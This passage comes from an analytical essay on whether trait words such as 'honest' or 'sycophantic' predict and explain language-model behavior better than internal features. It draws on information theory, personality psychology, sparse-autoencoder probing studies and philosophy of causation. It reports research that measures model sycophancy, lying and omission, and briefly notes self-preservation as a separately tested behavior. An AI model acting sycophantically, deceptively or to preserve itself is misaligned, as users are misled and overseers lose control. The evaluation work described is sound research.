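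The judge in such a test would need a rule for statements that are false of the model but true of the character. A model playing Charles Darwin in 1882, for example, denies any knowledge of DNA. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) use this example in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* to ask whether a persona changes only a model's output or also its internal representation of what is true. Given such a rule, a fictionalist could easily accept a total of 474 or 669 bits, since in both cases the trait goes with the character. A total of 509 would be harder to accept, because the same honesty would then have appeared in five different characters that share only the model.

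## Whether a trait predicts behavior better than its parts

The bit counts compared honesty labels only with a plain list of outcomes and with further labels. The labels also need to be compared with the features inside a model. Given unlimited data, they cannot predict behavior better than those features, because a trait score calculated from a set of features contains no information that the features lack.

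### An inequality that favors the parts

Let F stand for the values of some features, T for a trait score that someone calculates from them, and B for the behavior to predict. The mutual information I(B;F) is the number of bits of uncertainty about B that disappear, on average, for someone who learns F. Because F fixes T, this quantity has two parts:

I(B;F) = I(B;T) + I(B;F|T)

The last term is the information about behavior that the features add once the trait score is known. It is zero or positive, so I(B;F) ≥ I(B;T). A trait score made by adding, averaging or rounding feature values can lose some of their information about behavior, but it can't contain more than they do.

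Suppose a model has a flattery feature and an agreement feature, each independently active in half of its replies, and its sycophancy score is the number of active features. If the model endorses a user's false claim exactly when the agreement feature is active, the features predict endorsement perfectly and carry one bit of information about it. The score predicts endorsement perfectly when it is 0 or 2, but half the time it is 1 and endorsement is as likely as not, so the score carries half a bit. Now suppose the chance of endorsement is 10%, 50% or 90% for scores of 0, 1 and 2, whichever feature is active. Then the score and the features each carry about 0.27 bits. In this second case the trait screens off its parts, meaning that once the score T is known, the features F add no information about the behavior B, or I(B;F|T) = 0.

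If a trait screens off its parts, meaning that the parts add nothing to the prediction once the trait is known, it predicts behavior as well as they do. It can't predict better than they do unless the prediction is fitted from a limited number of examples, has to be made with fewer resources, or is applied in situations unlike those used to fit it.

Limited data can matter a lot, because anyone who predicts from features has to estimate a weight for each one, and every estimate is a little wrong. For ordinary linear regression on well-behaved data, with p predictors and n examples, the expected error on new cases is about

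error = u × (1 + p/(n − p − 1))

where u is the share of the variation that even the best weights would leave unexplained. Suppose 100 features could explain 30% of the variation in some behavior and a single trait score could explain 25%. With 500 examples, the features leave an error of 0.88 and the trait 0.75, so the trait is far ahead. With 10,000 examples the figures are 0.71 and 0.75, and the features win. The two draw level at about 1,500 examples. Methods that shrink uncertain weights toward zero would usually let the features catch up sooner.

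This calculation assumes that the trait score already exists. If researchers had to use the same 500 examples to learn how to combine the 100 features into a score, the advantage would vanish. The score helps only because someone already learned the combination from other behaviors and it still works for this one. People who use a trait word make roughly the same assumption, that a pattern learned from some behaviors will hold for others.

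The inequality applies only within one population of cases, so a rule that uses features well in one setting can do worse than a cruder rule in another. It also applies only when T is a function of F. A tester who calls a model honest after reading 200 of its conversations has not calculated this judgment from a list of features, and may have noticed something that an incomplete list leaves out.

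### Closure

A trait word should also help predict the trait itself, without anyone having to inspect the model's activations. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, give a precise version of this requirement. They take a detailed process X and a coarse-grained process Z that depends on it, and call Z informationally closed if

I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

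In other words, someone who knows the whole detailed history can predict the future of Z no better than someone who knows only Z's history. Their example is a computer running the command c = a + b. The value of c depends on a and b, and the spins of the electrons in the transistors make no difference.

The idea is easiest to see in a Markov chain, a process whose next step depends only on its present state. Suppose a chatbot's turns form such a chain. In each turn it flatters the user, falsely agrees, or does neither, and we call the first two "sycophantic". If the chance that it does neither in the next turn is 30% after both flattery and false agreement, then knowing which of the two occurred doesn't help predict whether later turns will be sycophantic. Mathematicians call such a chain lumpable. If the chances are instead 60% after flattery and 10% after false agreement, the prediction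 depends on which one just occurred.

Some chains are only weakly lumpable, meaning the grouping works from some starting conditions but not others. A trait word that grouped states this way could predict behavior well in a company's own tests and fail once users began their conversations differently. Rosas and colleagues show that strongly lumpable groupings, which depend only on the chances of moving between states, guarantee closure, while weakly lumpable ones may not.

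They also proved that informational closure is equivalent to causal closure, in which any difference that affects the future of Z is already a difference in Z. *Emergence* (2025) explains this in terms of control, using the example of a programmer who reliably changes what the hardware does by changing a program's code, without tracking any electrons. The guarantee holds only if X is a complete description of the system; otherwise, closure is a best guess. Researchers can record every activation of a model they run themselves, which nobody can do for a brain, but a list of features extracted from those activations is incomplete.

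Closure alone is too easy to satisfy. As Rosas and colleagues point out, pure noise is closed, since neither its own past nor anything else predicts it. A sycophancy score that varied randomly between conversations would therefore be closed. A trait word is useful only if the trait's past predicts a good deal about its future, and predicts as much as the details do.

### Schoolchildren who cheat

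Psychologists have argued for almost a century about whether traits predict what people do, starting with studies of honesty. *Studies in the nature of character* (Hartshorne, Maller and colleagues, 1928) reported on a large project, led by Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May, that gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal when they thought nobody would find out. Honesty in one situation only weakly predicted honesty in another, with correlations that later writers usually put at around 0.2. A child who copied answers in class was only slightly more likely than the others to cheat at a game. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel argued that broad traits predict particular actions too weakly for psychologists to rely on them as much as they had.

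Seymour Epstein replied that a single action is like a single question on an exam. Nobody would judge a student on one question, and nobody should judge a character on one opportunity to cheat. When Epstein averaged behavior over many occasions, as *Change is Hard* (2026) recounts in a study of video-game players, people became much more consistent. The Spearman–Brown formula shows why. If the average correlation between situations is r, a total over k situations has a reliability of

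reliability = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

With r = 0.2 and k = 20, this is 4/4.8, or 0.83. So the children's total honesty scores over 20 situations would correlate 0.83 with their totals over 20 more situations of the same sort.

But averaging doesn't make single actions much easier to predict. The correlation between a 20-situation total and behavior in one new situation is √k × r / √(1 + (k − 1) r), which is 0.41 here, and adding more situations can't raise it above √r, or 0.45. So even a highly reliable total accounts for only about 17% of the variation in what children do next. Epstein's figure is the relevant one for a company that wants to know how often a chatbot will mislead its customers over a year, but someone about to rely on a model for one important decision has to use Mischel's.

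High reliability doesn't show that the total measures one thing, either. Suppose 10 of the 20 situations involve lying and 10 involve stealing. Any two situations within a group correlate 0.42, and situations in different groups don't correlate at all. The average correlation is still 0.2 and the reliability is still 0.83, even though lying and stealing are now unrelated. We can check for this by comparing how well the total and its parts predict a new case. The total over all 20 situations correlates 0.43 with a new opportunity to lie, but the total over the 10 lying situations alone correlates 0.61. In the original example, where every pair correlates 0.2, using only half of the situations would have lowered the correlation with a new case from 0.41 to 0.38. So whether a whole trait predicts better than one of its parts depends on whether the other parts add information about the new case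 or just noise.

Later research has mostly reached a compromise. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) describes work by William Fleeson, who treats a personality as a characteristic spread of behavior around an average. In that work, stable differences between people typically account for 20% to 40% of the variation in how they express broad traits, and the rest occurs within the same person. Mischel and Yuichi Shoda later argued that this variation has a pattern. One person may reliably be honest with friends and dishonest with officials, and another the reverse. Both have the same average honesty, so the average leaves out what is most predictable about them.

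Experiments on adults suggest the same. In Markowitz (2021), 114 people had a chance to cheat for real gains, in conditions that either encouraged or discouraged cheating. Both personality scores and the situation predicted cheating, but personality mattered more in some situations than in others. Data from 5,757 people in other laboratories supported this. If a trait's effect depends on the situation, the trait word alone cannot screen off its parts, though it might for someone who also knows the situation.

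### Single questionnaire items

Personality psychologists can compare traits with their parts because a trait score is a sum of answers to questionnaire items. The usual traits are the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. René Mõttus and others have found that the items often predict outcomes in people's lives better than these totals do. In a 2018 study, Anne Seeboth and Mõttus predicted 40 outcomes using a 50-item questionnaire from a long-running British survey of about 8,700 people. They fitted models on some of the people and tested them on others, and models using the individual items generally predicted better than models using the Big Five totals.

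The error formula predicts this result. Estimating 50 weights from several thousand people adds only about 1% error, so the extra detail at the fine level does almost no harm. A total can also dilute the part that predicts the outcome. If an item about overeating predicts body weight, adding it to items about worry and sadness makes a worse predictor of body weight. With 100 people instead of thousands, the totals might well have predicted better.

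But the items are sentences in which people describe themselves in everyday words. Like "flattery" and "agreement", they use existing vocabulary, so the results support narrower trait words over broader ones.

### Adding up what models do

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) studied language models much as Epstein studied people. They tested 24 models on 904 scenarios, many of which applied increasing pressure over several turns. A judge model scored each reply from 1 to 5 on one of 37 behaviors, such as avoiding sycophancy, protecting privacy and refusing to deceive. On a sample of 50 scenarios, the judge's scores correlated 0.84 with those of human raters.

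The models were far more consistent than the schoolchildren. The average correlation between two behaviors was 0.54, and the total score had a reliability of 0.98. The largest factor accounted for 60% of the variation, and the next for 8%. If every pair of behaviors correlated 0.54, the total over 37 behaviors would correlate about 0.73 with a similar new behavior, compared with 0.41 for the children. Someone who has a few test results for a model, but none on the behavior of interest, should therefore rely heavily on its general score.

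It is less clear what the score measures. Among the 19 models with a published capability score, it correlated 0.72 with capability, so about half of the variation in the score could reflect how able the models are. Petrova and Burden also note that developers may train for many of these behaviors together. If that is why the behaviors go together across today's models, a developer who trained for only one of them could break the pattern. The factor may also be unstable, because there were fewer models than behaviors.

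If one general score predicts nearly everything, "honest", "resistant to manipulation" and "accepting of human correction" may be several names for the same difference between models. A separate word is useful only if it adds information to the general score. Self-preservation is the clearest exception in the data. Its correlation with the general factor was −0.11, so a model's general score gives almost no information about it, and anyone worried about self-preservation has to test for it separately.

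### Asking models about themselves

An easier way to measure a trait is to ask the subject about it. Psychologists have long known the risks of this, and Hartshorne and May's *Testing the Knowledge of Right and Wrong* examined how children's moral standards related to their behavior. Researchers usually give language models a human personality questionnaire.

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave questionnaires to 12 models and then tested them for risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. Training the models to be assistants had made their answers more stable and humanlike. But only about 24% of the links between a self-reported trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction human studies suggest, compared with 50% expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its self-reported agreeableness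 but barely changed its sycophancy.

*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) suggests that assigned personalities are not always so superficial. It gave 13 fairly small models a range of characters to play, and in nine of the models, more agreeable characters were more sycophantic. Yet most of the models were less sycophantic when playing a character than when playing none. An agreeableness score could therefore rank one model's characters by sycophancy but be misleading about how the model behaves without them.

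The questionnaires might also have failed because the Big Five only weakly predict particular actions, even in people. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual human correlation at no more than about 0.20, compared with 0.47 for questions about whether a person intends to do a specific thing. The paper therefore compares both kinds of question on 11 models. A Big Five question might be whether the model sees itself as cautious, and a specific one whether it intends to flip cards carefully in the card game it is about to play. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the best Big Five trait correlated only 0.06 or 0.07 with risk-taking, sycophancy or honesty. The specific questions did much better, but they lost some of their predictive power when the task was in a new conversation.

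| Task | Specific questions, same conversation | Specific questions, separate conversations | Behavior in one conversation with behavior in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty (confidence that matches accuracy) | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

The last column explains much of the rest of the table. A model's sycophancy in one conversation did not correlate with its sycophancy in another under the same settings, so there was no stable tendency for any question to predict. The models had acted in line with their answers about deferring to others while those answers were still in the conversation. Implicit bias was almost perfectly stable, and the questions predicted it rather well, but the correlation was negative (−0.66). The more firmly a model said it intended to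 avoid bias, the more stereotyped its associations were. A correlation of −0.66 is as informative as one of 0.66, so these answers are useful to a forecaster who knows the relationship is reversed.

These correlations compare one model with itself under different settings, such as the wording of the system prompt and the amount of randomness in its replies, so they do not rule out differences between models. Petrova and Burden found that models differ widely in sycophancy, with average scores from 2.81 to 4.95 out of 5. A prediction that one model will be more sycophantic than another can therefore be sound, even if a prediction about how a single model's sycophancy will change with its settings is not.

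Another possibility is that the questionnaires ask about human traits that models don't have. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this with 300 items about things that chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers nobody asked for. The 25 models answered every item 30 times. Their answers formed five traits with reliabilities of at least 0.93, higher than those of most human questionnaires. But the average correlation between these traits and 151 people's ratings of the models' replies was 0.09. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. The people's ratings correlated 0.51 with those of judge models, so they could see real differences between the models.

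Verbosity did best of the five, with a correlation of 0.40, but even it did not predict how many words a model wrote. So aggregation can produce an extremely consistent measure of how a model describes itself that predicts little about how it acts. Contreras also found that checking a questionnaire only against judge models can make it seem more accurate than it is. Self-reported responsiveness, roughly how well a model adapts to and engages with users, correlated 0.53 with the judge models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's.

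Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, found a similar gap between how 25 models rate themselves and what they advise. They turned questionnaire statements into dilemmas, such as whether to buy a trip to Iceland in a sale that ends in five minutes. All the models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, but on dilemmas that divided human readers, most models recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. Recommending an action differs somewhat from taking it, and the instructions made the models pick a side, but the dilemmas matched the statements closely enough that a useful self-report should have predicted the advice better.

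The studies undermine any case for a trait word that rests on a model's answers about itself. They are not strong evidence against traits, because a model could have a trait and still misreport it every time.

### Reading traits from the inside

Researchers could instead skip the questionnaire and read the trait from the activations. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, obtain a trait direction by subtraction, from prompts that tell a model to show a trait strongly or to avoid it. They then measure how far along this direction the model's activations lie under a neutral prompt:

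score = low score + c × (high score − low score)

The low and high scores are a judge's ratings of the prompted replies. The value c runs from 0, where the neutral activations look like those of a model avoiding the trait, to 1, where they look like those of a model displaying it. With ratings of 10 and 90 and c = 0.4, the model scores 42. These scores vary much less than questionnaire scores when someone rewords the prompts. Contreras's questionnaire was also stable, but stability does not show that scores predict what a model does in other situations, and Ma and colleagues do not claim that theirs do.

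The parts can also be about as broad as the traits. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) used 500 pairs of reactions to the same situations to find sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that distinguish high from low levels of each Big Five trait. One feature was active in 347 of the conscientious reactions and only 31 of the careless ones, so it could classify 82% of them correctly by itself. That makes it look more like a rough version of the whole trait than a part of it. The best feature they selected for agreeableness could classify 66%. When they reworded the reactions, the figure for conscientiousness held up, but the one for neuroticism fell from 77% to 65%. All these figures are for recognizing a trait in written text, which is easier than predicting the model's own behavior.

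### Sparse features against plain probes

Several teams have tested whether SAE features predict better than a plain probe trained directly on all the activations. The inequality doesn't settle this in favor of the features. Either could predict better, because neither the features nor the probe's output is a function of the other. The features are also calculated from the activations, and some information is lost in that step because an SAE never reproduces the activations perfectly.

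Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE probes with plain probes on 113 yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a headline came from the front page. They expected SAE features to help most when examples were few or unbalanced, labels were wrong, or test cases differed from the training cases. A short list of meaningful features should need less data than thousands of raw numbers, as the error formula implies. To keep the comparison fair, they picked whichever of several methods did best on a validation set for each question, and tested whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the final result. With plenty of data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 questions, and adding SAE probes made the results slightly worse on average. Adding them brought no average improvement with scarce or unbalanced data either. With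 wrong labels, a plain probe did at least as well as an SAE probe in a direct comparison.

Plain probes also did better than SAE probes on unfamiliar cases, where we would most want a trait to help. For example, the researchers tested the probes on texts in a different language or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. One SAE probe, meant to detect the phrase "living room", relied partly on a feature for objects and materials in scientific experiments. Dropping features that seemed irrelevant improved this probe and one other. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once the team found a strong enough simple method to compare them with.

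At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found the same when they tried to detect harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of user prompts. Plain probes took little compute and worked very well, while SAEs did worse, so the team made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. *AxBench* (2025) reported that simple methods also beat SAEs at steering. In *Steering LLMs?* (2026), Jørgensen and Hansen disputed part of this. When they used labeled examples to choose and name the SAE features, steering with those features came close to LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that trains a small set of extra weights. Much of the earlier gap may therefore have come from choosing the wrong features.

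These results favor a single direction for each concept over a list of SAE features, but they support trait words less than they seem to. A plain probe gives one number, as a trait score does, but it learns a separate weight for every number in the activations, using examples of what it has to detect. Most of the 113 questions also had nothing to do with character. To justify using the word "honest", one would have to show that a direction found in some kinds of dishonesty predicts other kinds, which experiments on lying and deception could test.

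The results also don't show that the true parts of a trait would predict behavior worse than the trait does, because SAEs may not have found those parts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* built artificial data from known features and ran four types of SAE on it. Three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, even though those three accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. If SAEs also miss most of the true features in language models, their failures are weak evidence about whether finer features in general predict worse than traits.

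Some evidence suggests that better parts would work better than a single direction in new situations. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) considers networks that represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions. Different combinations of concepts can then produce the same activations, and no plain linear probe can tell them apart. In one test, the training data contained concepts 1 and 2 together, and 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. Linear probes and SAEs both failed on the missing combination. Sparse coding, which searches separately for the smallest set of features that explains each activation, recovered the concepts. A sycophancy probe could fail in the same way if it was trained on flattery of beginners and false agreement with experts, and then had to detect flattery of an expert.

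## Whether changing a trait has a definite effect

A trait could explain what caused a reply better than its features do, even if it predicts behavior no better. When a model lies to a customer, a defender of trait words can say that it lied because it was dishonest. A full record of its activations at that moment would include thousands of numbers that could have been slightly different without preventing the lie. This defense matters because some philosophers hold that to exist is to have causal powers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* explains. On that view, a trait that causes nothing is a candidate for elimination, however well it predicts.

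### A pigeon that pecks at red

In a 1992 example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a pigeon named Sophie has been trained to peck at red things and nothing else. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. Yablo thinks "because it was red" is a better explanation than "because it was scarlet." A scarlet target was enough to make Sophie peck, but a crimson one would have worked just as well, so citing scarlet would wrongly suggest that the exact shade mattered.

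Yablo says that red, unlike scarlet, is proportional to Sophie's pecking. *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* defines proportionality using a causal kind of screening off. One candidate cause screens off another if the effect would still have happened had the first occurred without the second. A cause is proportional to its effect if it screens off everything more specific and nothing less specific screens it off. Red screens off scarlet, because Sophie would have pecked at a red target of another shade. "Brightly colored" doesn't screen off red, because Sophie ignores bright green.

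On James Woodward's interventionist account, X is a cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y, where an intervention is a change to X that can affect Y only through X. By this standard scarlet is a cause too, since replacing the scarlet target with a blue one would stop the pecking. In *Explanatory Autonomy* (2018), Woodward still prefers to cite red, because people who know only that scarlet causes pecking don't know whether crimson does. But a table of every shade and Sophie's response to it would also leave nothing out, so Woodward holds that proportionality permits the coarser word without requiring it.

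The coarser variable is good enough when the finer ones are conditionally irrelevant, meaning that once the coarser variable is fixed, changing the finer ones makes no difference to the effect. Temperature and a few similar quantities almost meet this condition for a gas, since rearranging the molecules without changing those quantities hardly affects the gas's large-scale behavior. To test a trait word in the same way, an experimenter would hold the trait fixed, change the features behind it, and see whether the behavior stays the same.

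A trait can predict behavior as well as its component features do, even when changing the trait has no definite effect. If two features always rise and fall together, their sum predicts behavior as well as their separate values do. But raising only one of them may produce a result that no one could have predicted from observation alone.

If coarser causes are better, a cause even coarser than "red" might be better still. Suppose Sophie also pecks whenever someone tickles her. The philosopher Franklin-Hall pointed out that "red or tickled" then covers more of her pecking than "red" does, yet seems a worse explanation. Woodward replies that color and tickling are separate variables. An experimenter can set either one without the other, and a blindfold can block the effect of color but not of tickling. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* instead accepts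 "red or tickled" as the more proportional cause, if tickling is among the possibilities under study.

"Pleasing the user" could cover flattery, false agreement and correct answers, all of which may raise a user's rating of a chatbot. If only the rating mattered, one variable would be enough, but a company that wants to reduce only false agreement needs a separate variable for it. But being able to change two things separately is not enough to make them two traits. In principle, one could move the molecules of a gas one at a time, and temperature would still be a good variable. We also need to know whether the separate changes have different effects.

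### Whether the parts already do all the work

Jaegwon Kim, who gave the example of jade, also made a more general argument against higher-level causes, called the exclusion argument. It assumes that mental states are distinct from physical states but supervene on them, meaning that a mental state can't change unless the physical state does. If every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, and events don't routinely have two independent causes, then mental states don't cause physical events.

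Yablo illustrates it with a scene from Ray Bradbury's novel *Dandelion Wine*. A boy named Douglas stands in his grandparents' cupola at dawn, pointing and giving orders. The courthouse clock booms, the sun comes up, and Douglas believes he is conducting it all. We would call him deluded, because the clock's gears had already guaranteed the boom. But Douglas's neurons had also guaranteed that his finger would move. By the same reasoning, his decision to point had no effect on his finger. In the same way, a language model's activations already determine how likely each reply is, so the model's honesty would seem to have no effect on its replies.

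List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, reply that being sufficient for an effect is different from making a difference to it. On their account, a cause makes a difference if, in relevantly similar situations, the effect occurs when the cause is present and doesn't occur when it is absent. Suppose a drug cures patients only at doses of 150 mg or more, and a patient takes 150 mg and recovers. Taking at least 150 mg made the difference. Taking exactly 150 mg did not, because 200 mg would also have worked, and taking more than 50 mg did not, because 100 mg would not have worked.

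Their main example, taken from Woodward, is an experiment on monkeys at Caltech. Richard Andersen and colleagues recorded neurons in a brain region that encodes plans to reach, and their program predicted which of eight targets a monkey would reach for with 67.5% accuracy. The program used average firing rates, and many different sequences of individual firings produce the same average. If the monkey had formed the same intention through a different sequence, it would presumably still have reached for the same target. So the intention, rather than the particular sequence of firings, made the difference to which target the monkey reached for.

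List and Menzies conclude that exclusion can work in either direction. If an effect would still occur however the higher-level state was realized, the higher-level cause excludes its particular realization. If Sophie's trainer had taught her to peck only at crimson, crimson would instead exclude red. They also prove that both levels can make a difference at once. This happens when the higher-level state has the same realization in all the most similar situations, but a different realization would have removed the effect. Which case holds depends on the system, so nobody can rule out a trait word by logic alone.

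Kim could answer that he means causation in a stronger sense, in which a cause produces its effect. List and Menzies object that nobody has explained what production adds. If it means only that the effect reliably follows whatever the circumstances, then a man who takes contraceptive pills produces his own failure to get pregnant, even though he could not get pregnant without them.

Whatever production is, Kim's argument doesn't help anyone who wants to replace trait words with features, because it counts against features as well as traits. Many different sets of activations give a feature the same value, just as many give a trait the same score. If honesty has no effect of its own because the exact activations already produce the behavior, then features have none either. By the same reasoning, the activations have no effect of their own, because the voltages in the computer's transistors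 already produce the behavior.

### Total cholesterol

In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines imagine researchers who find that people with high cholesterol get more heart disease and therefore recommend diets that lower cholesterol. The researchers don't know that total cholesterol combines LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. Different diets change the two in different proportions. In the paper's invented figures, each is either low or high, and the total is medium when exactly one is high.

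| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of people | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 80% |
| High | High | High | 8% | 30% |

These figures do not determine what would happen if a doctor set someone's total cholesterol to medium. The risk would be 10% if the doctor raised HDL and 80% if the doctor raised LDL. The average risk in this population is about 48%, so the same change in the total could greatly lower or greatly raise the patient's risk. About 61% of people whose total is already medium have heart disease, but neither treatment would produce that figure.

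Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. A randomized trial would not expose the ambiguity. A trial of a drug that raised HDL and lowered LDL would find a risk of 10% for a medium total, and its data would not show that another drug could reach the same total with a risk of 80%. Researchers who steer a model along one "honesty direction" and see it become more honest have likewise tested only one way of changing the trait.

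In a second version of the example, the risk of heart disease is 10%, 30% or 80% when total cholesterol is low, medium or high, whichever kind of cholesterol accounts for the total. Total cholesterol then has a definite effect on heart disease. It still has no definite effect on another disease in the example, for which the risk is 20% when HDL is low and 90% when HDL is high, because a medium total can occur with either HDL level. A trait may likewise have a definite effect on one behavior but not on another, so a claim that it passes the test should specify the behaviors.

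*Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* combines this idea with Yablo's. It holds that the best cause of an effect is the coarsest variable whose values each have one definite effect, as red and not-red do for pecking. The paper also proves that definite causes "sink down", meaning that if a coarse variable is a cause with definite effects, so is every finer version of it. So if a trait passes the test, its features are causes too, whereas List and Menzies would sometimes exclude them. The trait's advantage is that a claim about it implies the matching claims about finer variables, but not the reverse.

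### One trait or two

Suppose a model's dishonesty score T is the sum of two features, F1 and F2. Researchers measure how often the model omits something a user needs to know and how often it lies outright. In case A, each feature raises both rates by 0.2 per unit. In case B, F1 raises only omission and F2 raises only lying, each by 0.4 per unit. The table also includes a case between these two.

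| Case | F1 up one unit | F2 up one unit | Half a unit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | omission +0.2, lying +0.2 | omission +0.2, lying +0.2 | omission +0.2, lying +0.2 |
| In between | omission +0.3, lying +0.1 | omission +0.1, lying +0.3 | omission +0.2, lying +0.2 |
| B | omission +0.4, lying 0 | omission 0, lying +0.4 | omission +0.2, lying +0.2 |

All three interventions raise T by one unit, but steering with half a unit of each feature gives the same result in every case. A trait direction found by subtraction is a fixed mixture of features, so steering with it is the same kind of experiment. Changing the steering strength wouldn't help, because doubling it doubles both effects in all three cases, and making it negative reverses them. So a single steering vector that reliably raises omission and lying together cannot show whether dishonesty is one trait or two, but changing each feature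 separately can. The sycophancy experiment used this method by steering flattery and false agreement separately.

The same reasoning works for any number of features and behaviors, as long as the effects add up. Let E be a table with a row for each behavior and a column for each feature, where each entry is the change in that behavior when the feature rises by one unit. Let T be a weighted sum of the features:

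T = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + … + wₙFₙ

If T is all that matters, then any change to the features that leaves T the same must also leave every behavior the same. In case B, raising F1 by one unit and lowering F2 by one unit leaves T unchanged, yet omission rises by 0.4 and lying falls by 0.4. To rule out every such change, each row of E has to be a multiple of T's weights:

row for behavior j = cⱼ × (w₁, w₂, …, wₙ)

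If each row j of the table is cⱼ times T's weights, then behavior j changes by cⱼ for each unit of T, however T changed. Such a table has rank one unless every entry is zero. If some row is not a multiple of the weights, some change to the features leaves T the same but alters that row's behavior. So if the features affect the behaviors at all, T suffices only if the table has rank one and its rows are proportional to T's weights. In case A, both rows are (0.2, 0.2), which is proportional to the weights (1, 1). In case B, the rows are (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4), so the table has rank two and T does not suffice.

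A trait can also lack a definite effect because its score has the wrong weights. Suppose F1 raises omission by 0.3 and lying by 0.6, while F2 raises them by 0.1 and 0.2. The table has rank one, but the sum of the features has no definite effect, because raising it by one unit through F1 has three times the effect of doing so through F2. A score of 3F1 + F2 would fix this. The researchers should keep the word and change how they measure it, whereas in case B no choice of weights would help.

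Testing only one behavior can't reveal a second trait, because a table with a single row can't have a rank above one. In the original cholesterol example, LDL minus HDL would be a fairly good single score for heart disease. Other diseases in the example depend on HDL alone or LDL alone, so no single score works for all of them.

The test gives stronger evidence against a trait than for it. Adding features or behaviors to the table can raise its rank but never lower it. If researchers reliably find that two features affect two behaviors in different proportions, no later discovery about other features can bring the rank back down to one. But a table with rank one could still fail the test if someone finds a feature that nobody had thought to change. HDL was such a feature for the cholesterol researchers, who did not know about it.

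Measurements are noisy, so no real table will have a rank of exactly one, and researchers have to measure how close it comes. A standard method, the singular value decomposition, finds the nearest rank-one table. That table accounts for 100% of the sum of the squared effects in case A, 80% in the case in between and 50% in case B.

These percentages, unlike the rank, depend on the units of the features. If the researchers in case B measured F2 in units a tenth as large, each unit would raise lying by only 0.04 and the figure would rise from 50% to 99%. A sensible unit for each feature is the amount it typically varies in real conversations.

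### Matching a coarse model to a detailed one

Adding up effects works only for fairly small changes, because a model can't lie more than 100% of the time and one feature's effect may depend on the level of another. The theory of causal abstraction covers the general case. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use it in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* to explain when a system such as a neural network carries out a simpler computation.

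The theory compares a detailed model L with a coarse model H. A map τ translates detailed states into coarse ones, and a map ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H. For every detailed intervention i that ω covers, the two models have to satisfy

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

On the left, someone makes the change in the detailed model, runs it, and then coarse-grains the result. On the right, someone makes the corresponding change in the coarse model and runs that. The answers must match. (Closure, by contrast, requires only that a coarse process predict its own future as well as the details do.)

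For the dishonesty score, τ adds F1 and F2 to get T and leaves the omission and lying rates unchanged. In case A, raising either feature by one unit in the detailed model raises both rates by 0.2, and so does raising T by one unit in the coarse model. In case B, raising a feature by one unit in the detailed model raises the lying rate by either 0 or 0.4, depending on the feature. A coarse model based on T can include only one effect for a one-unit rise in T, so it can't match both results.

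Geiger and colleagues illustrate the theory with a task psychologists give to small children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether both pairs show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. A natural way to solve it is to check whether each pair matches and then compare the answers. If a network works this way, changing its internal answer about the first pair from "same" to "different" should reverse its final answer.

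Geiger and others had earlier found this computation in a trained network, though no set of neurons represented "the first pair matches". They found that variable only after rotating the space of activations, which means describing the space with new directions instead of individual neurons. This gives some support to looking for traits along directions.

But the test becomes trivial if researchers may use any map from detailed states to coarse ones. Geiger and colleagues discuss a theorem by Sutter and others which implies that, under mild conditions, a network that solves a task carries out every algorithm for solving it. The maps can be so contrived that the researchers who proved they exist struggled to find them in experiments. With that much freedom, someone could credit a model with almost any inner trait that fits its behavior.

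Geiger and colleagues accept that the network carries out all these algorithms, but they deny that each one explains its behavior. A good explanation should also hold for new inputs. If a network can tell whether a price lies between two numbers, the same internal variables should work when the price is in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. There is evidence that variables found with linear maps help predict behavior on such variations. Researchers who test a trait should therefore fix the formula for T on one set of conversations and then intervene in others. The rank-one test leaves less room for contrived formulas because it allows only a weighted sum.

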